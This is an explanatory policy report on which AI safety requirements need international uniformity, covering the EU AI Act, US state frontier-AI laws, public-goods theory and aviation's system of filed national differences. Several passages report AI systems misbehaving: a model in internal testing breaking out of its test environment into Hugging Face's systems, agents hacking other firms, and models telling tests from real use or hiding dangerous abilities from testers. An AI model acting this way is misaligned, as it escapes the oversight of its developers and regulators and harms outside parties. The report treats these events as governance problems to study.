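# Which AI safety requirements must be the same everywhere, and which can vary by country

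## Ways to align safety rules across countries

AI safety requirements are duties that governments place on the companies that build and sell advanced artificial intelligence, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and reporting accidents. Until recently, companies took most of these steps voluntarily. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found only a few jurisdictions starting to turn such practices into law. The European Union, China, South Korea and several American states now have binding rules, which differ from one another. Harmonization means any arrangement that brings national rules closer together, from identical rules to shared reporting formats. A country that adopts a common rule gives up some freedom to fit the rule to its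 own courts, regulators and industries, so governments have to decide which requirements need to be the same everywhere and which can safely vary.

A company that trains a model in California, runs it from its own data centre near London and sells access to hospitals in Germany could have to report a single break-in under up to three laws, each with its own definition of a reportable incident. If intruders copied the model and the customers' account records from the data centre, California law would give the company 15 days to report the theft to the state, provided it met the statute's definition of a "critical safety incident". British data-protection law would give it 72 hours to notify the privacy regulator, but only about the account records, not the model. EU law would require it to report a serious incident "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission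 that supervises the most capable models.

### Basic terms

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, so its developer cannot recall the copies.

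An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Evaluations have become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release. An incident is an event in which a model causes serious harm, or escapes its developer's control in a way that could cause such harm, though the exact definition varies by law.

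Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in for the model's ability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, a group it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats this group as the Act's counterpart to frontier models.

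### From a uniform rule to no coordination

Countries can align their rules more or less tightly. The forms below run from the tightest to the loosest.

| Form | What the countries do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | Apply one rule in the same form, with no departures | Two motor ships meeting head-on each turn to starboard, whatever flag they fly |
| Minimum standard | Meet a common floor, and go higher if they wish | EU workers get at least four weeks' paid holiday, and some countries give more |
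| Shared measurement or format | Measure or record things the same way, and set their own limits | Passports carry the same machine-readable strip, and each country decides who gets one |
| Mutual recognition | Accept each other's approvals or test results in place of their own | A tourist rents a car with a driving licence from home |
| Filed differences | Keep a common standard and give formal notice of each departure from it | A pilot looks up a country's listed departures from the international flight rules |
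| No coordination | Write their own rules | A traveller packs a plug adapter |

This order is rough because it reflects only how much freedom a country keeps over the text of its own rules. Mutual recognition lets each country keep its own rules but requires a great deal of trust, because a careless approval abroad becomes valid at home. Real arrangements also mix the forms. Banking, for example, combines minimum standards with peer review, in which officials from other countries examine a country's rules.

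Writers on AI policy often call this kind of alignment "interoperability". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and treats harmonization as effectively the same idea. The reasons it gives for interoperability are mostly commercial, namely easier trade and lower barriers for new firms. It also gives a reason that bears directly on safety, which is to stop firms from shopping around for the lightest regulator, a practice usually called regulatory arbitrage.

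### Floors and ceilings

EU lawyers distinguish two kinds of common rule. Under minimum harmonization, EU law sets a minimum standard and member states may protect people more strictly, as with the EU's rule on paid holiday. Under maximum harmonization, member states may neither fall short of the EU rule nor go beyond it. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices works this way. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that Belgium could not keep a general ban on bundled offers to consumers, because the ban went further than the directive. The AI Act leans toward maximum harmonization. Under its opening recital, member states may not add their own restrictions on AI unless the Act expressly allows them. The Act does allow some, including stronger protection for workers.

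International safety rules that set only a minimum let the country that first notices a new danger act on it. Adding a maximum makes that country wait for everyone else, but it gives companies one set of rules to follow and regulators one set to learn to enforce.

The United States is having this argument now. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sets out the company's view that states should pass matching laws until Congress adopts a national standard, because a patchwork diverts money and staff from safety, especially at small companies. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the main state requirements into federal law and then preempt, or displace, the states' own laws. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that Congress can easily preempt state law, but the evaluation methods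 and certified auditors the federal scheme relies on do not yet exist, so the country could lose the state laws and have nothing working in their place. Congress could meet that objection by delaying preemption until the tests are ready, but the states would still lose the power to respond first to the next danger, which is the more basic worry about ceilings.

### Four layers of one requirement

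A safety requirement has four layers: the outcome it requires, the measure or threshold that triggers it, the evidence a company must produce, and the enforcement behind it. The EU's rule on systemic risk has all four. Countries can align each layer separately, so asking whether a whole rule should be the same everywhere is usually too coarse.

The required outcome is that providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main ones: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, AI-assisted hacking, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights.

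A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that a model will cross it. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

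As evidence, the provider must run and document evaluations, including adversarial tests in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

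California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, aims at much the same outcome as the EU's rules. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. But its training threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore carries the full systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under SB 53. Two governments could agree to the same wording on mitigating catastrophic risk and still regulate different models.

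Laws can also differ in whether their duties begin when a company develops a model or when it releases it. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model in internal testing broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the case exposed a gap in the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. OpenAI had not released the model. Illinois's new frontier AI law lists development among the activities it covers, but the commentary notes that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment.

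The gap may be smaller than the commentary suggests. The European Commission counts some internal uses as placing on the market, including those that affect the rights of people in the Union, and a break-in at another company might qualify. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, with lawyers disputing how far the Act reaches.

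American states have begun to align some layers of their AI safety rules and leave others alone. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws that let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's, provided a state agency has found the federal standard at least substantially equivalent. This is close to mutual recognition, but it works in only one direction. The California and New York clauses cover the reporting of critical safety incidents, and Illinois also includes the safety framework and independent audits. The states keep their enforcement role, so a developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaches it has violated state law.

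### Frontier-AI rules in late 2026

The table sets out the main rules for frontier developers. The EU and American rows show the rules as of autumn 2026. The Chinese, British and South Korean rows show the rules as of the start of 2026, which may have been amended since.

| Place | Main duties | Trigger | Enforcement and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate models, report serious incidents, secure the model | Placing on the EU market, with more than 10^25 operations or by designation | AI Office. Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
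| US, federal | No comprehensive statute | None | Executive order of June 2026, and a framework for government cyber testing in preparation that summer |
| California | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | More than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Attorney General, civil penalties. Since January 2026 |
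| New York | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Department of Financial Services. From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Safety framework, incident reports, independent audits | Covers development as well as deployment | Enacted in 2026 |
| China | Security assessment and algorithm filing before public launch, labels on AI-generated content | Public services able to shape opinion, with no compute threshold | Cyberspace Administration. Since August 2023, labels since September 2025 |
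| UK | No general AI statute. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers | None | Existing regulators, each in its own field |
| South Korea | Manage risks across the model's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents | 10^26 operations, among other criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT. Since January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |

The American state laws mainly require developers to write down their safety commitments, publish them and report failures. They leave the content of those commitments largely to the companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. China's rules focus on a check before launch and on how a service might affect public opinion. California and New York could agree on a common format for safety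 reports fairly easily, but it would be of little use to China's regulator, whose main tool is the pre-launch filing.

Differences can remain even when one jurisdiction deliberately copies another's rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments in March 2026 addressed this objection by aligning the Act with California's law. The legislature adopted key definitions from that law but kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. From January 2027, developers subject to both laws will probably report to both states within 72 hours, so California would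 receive reports earlier without amending its law.

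## How one country's divergence can undo a rule elsewhere

Economists call the effect of one place's rules or activities on people elsewhere a spillover. New York's reporting deadline will probably help people in California, but spillovers can also do harm. If every country but one bans the release of a model that can help people make pathogens, a company in the remaining country can still put the weights online, and the bans elsewhere then give little protection. Other rules work almost as well when one country departs from them. The difference depends mostly on how the efforts of separate countries combine.

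### How separate efforts combine

Protection from a shared danger is usually a public good, meaning that one country's use of it leaves no less for the others, and nobody can exclude a country for failing to contribute. Every country therefore has some reason to free-ride, or let the others do the work. In the harshest case, the protection the whole group gets, X, equals the smallest contribution, xᵢ, made by any member. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) writes this as X = min xᵢ. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods in much the same way, into weakest links, combined efforts and single best efforts. Todd Sandler, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), added goods that deliver nothing until total contributions pass a threshold.

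Suppose five countries each put in 9 units of effort, and then one of them cuts its effort to 1.

| How efforts combine | Formula | Protection with five at 9 | Protection after one drops to 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, x_N) | 9 | 1 | Eradicating smallpox |
| Sum | X = x₁ + … + x_N | 45 | 37 | Cutting the emissions that thin the ozone layer |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, x_N) | 9 | 9 | Inventing a polio vaccine |
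| Threshold (here T = 30) | Full if x₁ + … + x_N ≥ T, otherwise none | Full | Full | Flood defences for a region |

The threshold case tolerates one departure but not two, because a second country's cut would leave a total of 29.

As long as smallpox circulated anywhere, every country had to keep vaccinating. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Somalia's government later collapsed, and for that reason a commentary in Resources, written after the 2007 climate conference in Bali, offered the guess that the campaign would probably fail if the world tried it again. A country can therefore block eradication because it is unable to take part, as well as by refusing. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, eradication required about $100 million in extra international spending over ten years and saved about $1.35 billion every year afterwards.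 The campaign still nearly failed, because some poor countries could not eliminate the disease without help and rich countries gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required of them.

Under a weakest-link rule, where everyone's protection depends on the least careful country, a country that shirks loses protection too, so theory predicts little free riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because a government that permits a risky release may gain investment and prestige from it, and may sincerely think the danger is small.

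A weakest-link requirement protects everyone only as well as the least compliant relevant country does. It calls for a minimum standard, but not necessarily for identical rules. In the table, a country that raises its effort from 9 to 12 harms nobody, but it also gains nothing because the minimum stays the same. Sandler expects countries to match the lowest contribution for this reason, so one lax country can lead the others to lower their effort even if none of them competes with it for business.

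Sandler also describes a "weaker link" case, in which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still add something. Measures against the spread of a regional disease work this way. Many AI safety requirements are probably closer to this case than to the one in which only the smallest contribution counts. If one country fails to stop its companies' models from helping hackers, software makers elsewhere can still reduce the damage by patching their products, at some expense.

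### How many countries could break the rule

Suppose a rule fails if any one country departs from it, and each of N countries departs with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all comply is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one departs is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Countries (N) | Chance of at least one departure, p = 1% | Chance of at least one departure, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
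| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 193 | 86% | Almost 100% |

If a rule needed all 193 members of the United Nations to comply, and each independently had a 1 percent chance of departing from it, the rule would have about an 86 percent chance of failing. If it needed only five such countries, the chance would be about 5 percent. To match that with 193 countries, each would need a chance of departing of about 0.03 percent.

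Real governments do not decide independently. They watch one another, go through the same recessions and hear from the same companies. If they tend to move together, at least one departure is less likely than the formula implies, and if they always act as one, the chance is p. But departures then come in clusters, and a first departure can make the next more likely. Dependence can also make at least one departure more likely than the formula implies. Barrett describes "chicken games", in which a country does best by differing from the rest, and a government might well gain most by being lax while everyone else is strict. The percentages therefore show how quickly the risk grows with N, and are not forecasts.

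*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) reaches the same formula without assuming that anyone is selfish. In its model, several agents can each take an action that affects everybody. Each wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but estimates its value with a random error. If the action is harmful, p is the chance that one agent's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, p is about 16 percent. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50 percent with four agents and 58 percent with five. In one of the paper's examples, twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and lowers the temperature for all of them.

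Bostrom and colleagues propose that each agent be more cautious than its own estimate suggests. Under their assumptions, each of two agents should act only when its estimate of the value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four agents only when its estimate exceeds 1. By this reasoning, a government about to approve a model that other governments have judged too dangerous should treat its own optimism as a warning sign.

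The model also implies that having many agents who could take an action is an advantage if the action is good, because one of them probably will. Where a single agent can block an action, the result is too little action instead of too much. For example, if an agreement requires unanimous consent to tighten a rule, any member can block a good change by mistake.

N counts only the capable countries, meaning those where the regulated activity can take place, so it differs from one requirement to another. A handful of countries can train a frontier model, but almost any country has people who can run an open-weight model, at least a small one. A safeguard can therefore depend on about five governments while a developer keeps the weights to itself, and on nearly all governments as soon as someone publishes them. N also grows as training becomes cheaper.

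An agreement among few countries is easier to enforce as well as less likely to fail. In Barrett's example, two countries share a polluted lake. Each can threaten to stop cutting its pollution if the other stops, and would carry out the threat because cutting alone is not worthwhile. With many countries the threat is weaker, because those that stop cooperating to punish one defector also hurt themselves. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead without it.

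### How divergence travels

The most direct route is copying, because anyone who has a model's weights can send them across a border as easily as any other file. Barrett's closest parallel is drug resistance. If doctors in one country prescribe antibiotics carelessly, resistant bacteria can develop there and spread through travel and trade to countries that prescribed with care. Those countries can limit the damage through better public health but cannot keep the bacteria out altogether.

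A model can also affect another country without leaving its home data centre. People abroad use it through a website or an app, and increasingly the model acts on computers elsewhere, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The host country's government can order the company to switch the model off. Other governments can block the service, but determined users find ways around a block, and blocking does little against a model that is attacking from outside. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that this kind of cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains, so liability law confined to one territory will become less and less adequate. It looks for alternatives in fields that already compensate people for such harm, including nuclear energy and vaccine injuries.

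A country's failure to share information can also cause harm elsewhere, though less visibly. During the SARS outbreak, Chinese authorities kept the disease secret, which prevented other countries from preparing, and within weeks it had spread around the world. As Barrett points out, China broke no reporting duty. The International Health Regulations then in force required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The rule was the same for every country, but it failed because it listed only known diseases and SARS was new. If a developer discovers that its model can hide dangerous abilities from testers, and its government doesn't require it to report this, other governments may go on trusting tests that no longer work.

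Competitive pressure can lead a country to change its rules even when nothing harmful has crossed its border. Suppose countries A and B both require thorough safety tests before a company releases a model. If only one country drops the tests, it attracts business worth 3 from the other. Each country that drops the tests creates an expected harm of 4, split equally between the two.

| | B keeps the tests | B drops the tests |
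|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the tests** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A drops the tests** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B keeps the tests, A gets 1 by dropping them and 0 by keeping them. If B drops them, A loses 4 by dropping them too and 5 by keeping them. A therefore does better by dropping the tests whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop the tests and end up with −4, though each would have had 0 if both had kept them. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

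The better choice changes if the whole harm of 4 stays in the country that drops the tests. A country that drops them alone gains 3 in business and suffers 4 in harm, for a result of −1. A country that drops them in response to the other ends at −4, while keeping them would leave it at −3. Keeping the tests is now better in both cases, although the total harm and the business at stake have not changed. A government whose own country suffers all the harm from its lax rules has a reason to stay strict and needs less help from a treaty.

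Domestic harm does not always give a country enough reason to keep the tests. If the business were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would drop them even if all the harm stayed at home. Commercial rivalry can therefore weaken rules on purely domestic harm too, if governments think enough money is at stake. Real governments do not have a table of payoffs, and a company that threatens to leave has a strong incentive to exaggerate both numbers.

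A government may relax its rules because it believes companies will otherwise move abroad, even if none has yet done so. IPWatchdog's *Is AI’s Copyright World Flat, or Will AI Flatten the Copyright World?* (2024) predicted that AI companies would use differences between national copyright laws as leverage to loosen the stricter ones. It quoted a submission to an American consultation in which OpenAI warned that copyright limits could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints".

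### Whether developers move to laxer countries

There is little evidence that AI developers relocate to escape safety rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), warns that developers might shift work to countries with fewer restrictions, but gives no example of one that did. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold examine the incentives more closely in *AI regulation* (2025), which treats regulation as a game between governments and companies. Once a government sets a rule, a company can comply, evade it or withdraw from the market. If the company evades the rule, the government can tolerate that or enforce the rule more strictly, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.

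Lancieri and colleagues' examples concern withdrawal more than relocation. Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than follow its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. When a company withdraws, the strict country's rule remains intact but its residents go without the product. This is a different problem from the one created when a company moves its laboratory and keeps its customers. They also suggest that the American executive order of January 2025, which cancelled several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, may invite companies to shift operations to the United States, but they do not measure whether any did.

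Divergence can also raise standards elsewhere. When the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple changed its phones worldwide because separate versions would have cost more. Lancieri and colleagues call this unilateral imposition, better known as the Brussels effect, and count it as one of four possible outcomes for AI. The others are a set of local regimes that tolerate some evasion, international harmonization, and a full split into separate national systems. They think harmonization and a Brussels effect are both unlikely in the short to medium term, and expect countries to go their own way on matters such as computing infrastructure while cooperating where it benefits them. They see a trade-off between leaving room for arbitrage, when governments accept differences between their rules, and fragmenting the market, when each government insists on its own.

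Copyright is a better test case than safety law because countries already differ on whether a company may copy protected works to train a model. *Location Is All You Need* argues that developers may move their operations to countries where this copying is clearly lawful. Anupam Chander, in a report summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), asks whether a company could train a model in a permissive country and offer it in a stricter one without being liable there.

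In an English case, the photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for using its pictures to train the model. Getty withdrew that claim during the trial, admitting that it had no evidence of any training or development in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). This also ended a related claim about Getty's database rights, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

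That left an indirect route, because British law also forbids importing or dealing in an article while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article, since making them in Britain would have infringed its copyright (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument, finding that the model does not store or reproduce the photographs. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. According to Mondaq, her order also records that the court never decided the training claim.

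Nothing in the case suggests that Stability AI trained its model abroad to avoid British law. But because the training took place abroad, the British rule on copying for training did not apply, even though a British company was offering the model to British users. A safety rule that covered only models trained in Britain would have the same gap. Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. Tying the duty to the market reduces the incentive to move training elsewhere, but the duty does not cover a foreign developer that never offers its model in the EU.

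None of these works measures how much AI development has moved, as economists have done for bank lending. Relocation is therefore a plausible risk of unknown size, and on its own it is a poor reason to require the same rule everywhere. The case for uniformity is stronger when harm can spread abroad through copying or remote access, since neither requires a company to move.

### What cooperation is worth and what one departure costs

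*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to decide which AI rules need international cooperation. It compares nine policy areas using four factors that give governments a reason to cooperate. The benefits of cooperation were strong in five areas: oversight of companies that rent out computing power, content provenance (ways of showing where a picture or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management protocols. They were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution, and bias reduction. A summary of the same title by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner institutes, concludes that governments should handle those four nationally or with less international involvement.

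Dennis and colleagues ask where countries gain by cooperating. A government deciding whether a rule must be uniform also needs to know whether one country's departure would defeat it. The two questions often appear to have different answers, based on the judgements in the right-hand column below, which are not part of their framework.

| Factor | Why it favours cooperation | What a single departure does |
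|---|---|---|
| Cross-border externalities | One country's activity harms people in others | Can defeat the rule, if others cannot block the harm |
| Regulatory arbitrage | Companies can choose the laxest regulator | Can defeat the rule, if companies can move and still reach their customers |
| Uneven governance capacity | Some countries lack the staff or skill to regulate | Leaves a gap that others can often fill with money or expertise |
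| Interoperability | Differing rules and formats raise costs | Mostly inconveniences the country that departs and those who deal with it |

Interoperability is the clearest case of cooperation that needs little enforcement. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929, and Sweden in 1967, to reduce accidents with traffic from neighbouring countries. Barrett uses these switches to show that a country will often adopt a common standard out of self-interest. When Gibraltar drove on the left, the border was dangerous, but Spain's roads were still usable.

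A high place in the ranking is not enough to require uniformity. Incident monitoring ranks high, but the benefits of each country's reports roughly add up. Reports from ten countries remain useful if an eleventh sends none, although the missing report could be the one that mattered. Coordination can also matter in areas that rank low. Dennis and colleagues find lower or mixed benefits in coordinating chip distribution, but controlling chips may be one of the few ways for other countries to block a dangerous project in a country that rejects the rules.

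### Three questions to ask of a requirement

The effect of one country's divergence depends first on whether the harm crosses borders. A hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants harms people in the country where employers use it, and that country's courts and voters can deal with it. A model that helps someone make a contagious pathogen endangers people in other countries, who had no say in the rule. When the harm stays within one country, looser rules elsewhere matter mainly because they create competitive pressure, which the payoff example suggests governments can often resist.

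If the harm does cross borders, other countries may be able to block it. A government can refuse to approve a foreign medical device or order an app store to remove an app, but it has no comparable way to stop an infection or a file that people copy privately. Other countries can also block the harm before a dangerous model exists, if they control something that its developer needs. Blocking often works only partly, and then it is useful to know how much harm still gets through and how much the block costs.

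The last question is whether anyone can reverse the harm. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use the story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, which they say is worse when an action is irreversible. A company can withdraw a faulty remote service in hours, though that does not undo the damage already done. Once model weights are published, nobody can withdraw them. Countries can also reverse only what they know about, so a departure that stays secret for a year may be permanent by the time they discover it.

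A requirement is a weakest-link requirement when one country's failure to meet it can cause harm that crosses borders, that other countries cannot block and that nobody can reverse. Every country capable of causing such harm then has to meet at least the same minimum. If the harm stays within one country, that country can usually write its own rules. In the cases in between, rules can vary as long as other countries learn of a departure early enough to respond. The same model can also move from one category to another. While a developer offers a dangerous model only as a remote service, its home government can order a shutdown and other governments can restrict access. If someone steals the weights, both options largely disappear.

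## Aviation: common standards with declared national differences

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, lets countries depart from the common standards of civil aviation if they tell one another. It has 193 parties. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, which writes the standards and keeps track of national differences.

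### From a common standard to a filed difference

In Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, each country promises to help achieve "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in rules on aircraft, crews and airways. This is weaker than a promise to apply identical rules. ICAO's Council, a group of countries elected by the full membership every three years, adopts the common rules as annexes to the Convention. The 19 annexes cover subjects from pilot licences to dangerous cargo.

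An annex can contain standards and recommended practices. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024) defines a standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for safety or regularity, and a recommended practice as one whose uniform application is only desirable. Countries must report departures from standards, and ICAO's Assembly urges them to report departures from recommended practices too.

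Article 38 requires a country that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule necessary, to notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO must tell every other member. The country doesn't need anyone's permission to differ, and the Convention sets no date by which it must comply with the standard.

When ICAO changes a standard, every member has to decide whether to follow. ICAO (2025) gives the dates for a change to the annex on airport design:

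| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 March | The Council adopts the amendment |
| 30 March | ICAO writes to all members |
| 18 July | Deadline for members to object, after which the amendment takes effect |
| 3 October | Deadline for members to notify compliance or differences |
| 3 November | The amendment applies |

An amendment takes effect unless a majority of members object, so a country that does nothing accepts it. Article 38 gives countries sixty days from adoption to report a difference, but in practice ICAO gave them about seven months.

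Since 2011 countries have been able to file their differences online. Officials compare each standard in an annex with their own regulations and record either compliance or the details of the difference. By 2024, 188 countries had used the system.

Each country must also publish its significant differences in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the official handbook for anyone flying there. Oman and the United States both list them under the heading GEN 1.7, so a foreign pilot knows where to look. For example, *GEN 1.7 Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2025), from Oman's Civil Aviation Authority, lists a ban on flying above about 15,000 feet under visual flight rules, in which the pilot steers by sight.

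### One American difference, from regulation to licence

In October 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a rule on how pilots count their experience. Government agencies sometimes assign a second pilot to an aircraft that one pilot could legally fly alone. On certain large or jet aircraft, the second pilot may now log those hours toward a higher licence. ICAO's standard credits a co-pilot's hours only if the aircraft's certification or the operating rules require a co-pilot.

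The FAA's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* records the conflict under the number of the ICAO standard, 2.1.9.3. The entry quotes the standard, cites the rule of October 2024, and identifies the American regulation, stating explicitly that it does not satisfy the standard.

According to the entry, if a pilot uses such hours to qualify for an airline transport licence and does not otherwise meet ICAO's requirement, the FAA prints a limitation on the licence: "Holder does not meet the pilot in command aeronautical experience requirements of ICAO." Article 39 of the Convention requires this kind of endorsement. Under Article 40, the pilot may then fly internationally only with the permission of each country entered. A pilot who later logs enough hours of the kind ICAO requires can get a licence without the limitation.

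The United States therefore keeps its own rule at home, but other countries do not have to accept pilots who qualified under it. Those countries don't need to study American regulations to protect themselves, because the warning is on the licence.

Most differences have no such dramatic consequence, and they run in both directions:

| Subject | Common standard | National rule | Compared with the standard |
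|---|---|---|---|
| Highest altitude for visual flight | About 20,000 feet | 18,000 feet in the US, 15,000 in Oman | Stricter |
| Experience needed for a mechanic's licence | Four years, or two plus a training course | 30 months in the US | Looser |
| Age limit for commercial pilots | 65 on international flights with two pilots | 65 at US airlines, none for US charter flights | Looser for charter flights |
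| Speed below 10,000 feet | None in the annex on rules of the air | 250 knots in the US | Stricter |

Many declared differences hardly matter. For example, the FAA reports that the United States does not define "heading", and Oman reports that it prints certain charts on A4 paper. Readers have to pick out the few important differences from hundreds like these.

Cockpit voice recorders show how a country can differ from an international standard and later adopt it. In 2016 ICAO adopted a standard requiring recorders on new commercial aircraft above 27,000 kilograms, built from 2021, to keep the last 25 hours of sound. The United States kept its requirement at two hours, after which the recorder overwrites the oldest sound. American accident investigators listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which they lost recordings this way, and at least 14 more after that. In one, an Air Canada jet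 approaching San Francisco in 2017 lined up with a taxiway and flew over aircraft waiting there, and investigators could not hear what the crew had said because the recording had been overwritten.

Congress ordered the change in 2024, and FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) carried it out for new aircraft, at an extra cost of at most about $5,200 each. The American rule is now stricter than ICAO's standard because it covers smaller aircraft that the standard leaves out, so the FAA says it intends to file a difference. Article 38 treats stricter and looser rules the same way, which is sensible because foreign manufacturers need to know about both.

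The ten-year gap meant that airlines everywhere missed lessons they could have used, but it did not make any particular flight more dangerous, because a recorder helps only after something has gone wrong.

### Why other countries can tolerate departures

Article 33 requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences, but only if the requirements behind them equal or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. A country that files a difference and sets lower requirements loses its right to recognition for the aircraft or people concerned.

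Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft that fell short of an international airworthiness standard when its regulator certified it must carry a full list of the failings on or with its certificate. It may not fly internationally without the permission of the countries it enters. The Convention also lets inspectors search a foreign aircraft when it lands and check its papers.

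Article 32 also limits regulatory arbitrage by letting a country refuse to recognise, for flights over its own territory, licences that its nationals obtained from another country. The country can therefore bar a pilot who failed its test from flying at home on a licence from a less strict regulator abroad.

None of the amendments in force in 2006, as listed in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, changed Articles 12, 33 or 37 to 40.

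### The high seas, where no departures are allowed

Article 12 deals with the rules of the air, such as who gives way to whom. Every aircraft must follow the rules of the place where it is flying. Each country sets the rules over its own territory and should keep them as close to ICAO's as possible. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules apply "without exception", according to the foreword to Annex 2, which contains them. Annex 2 has contained no recommended practices since 1951.

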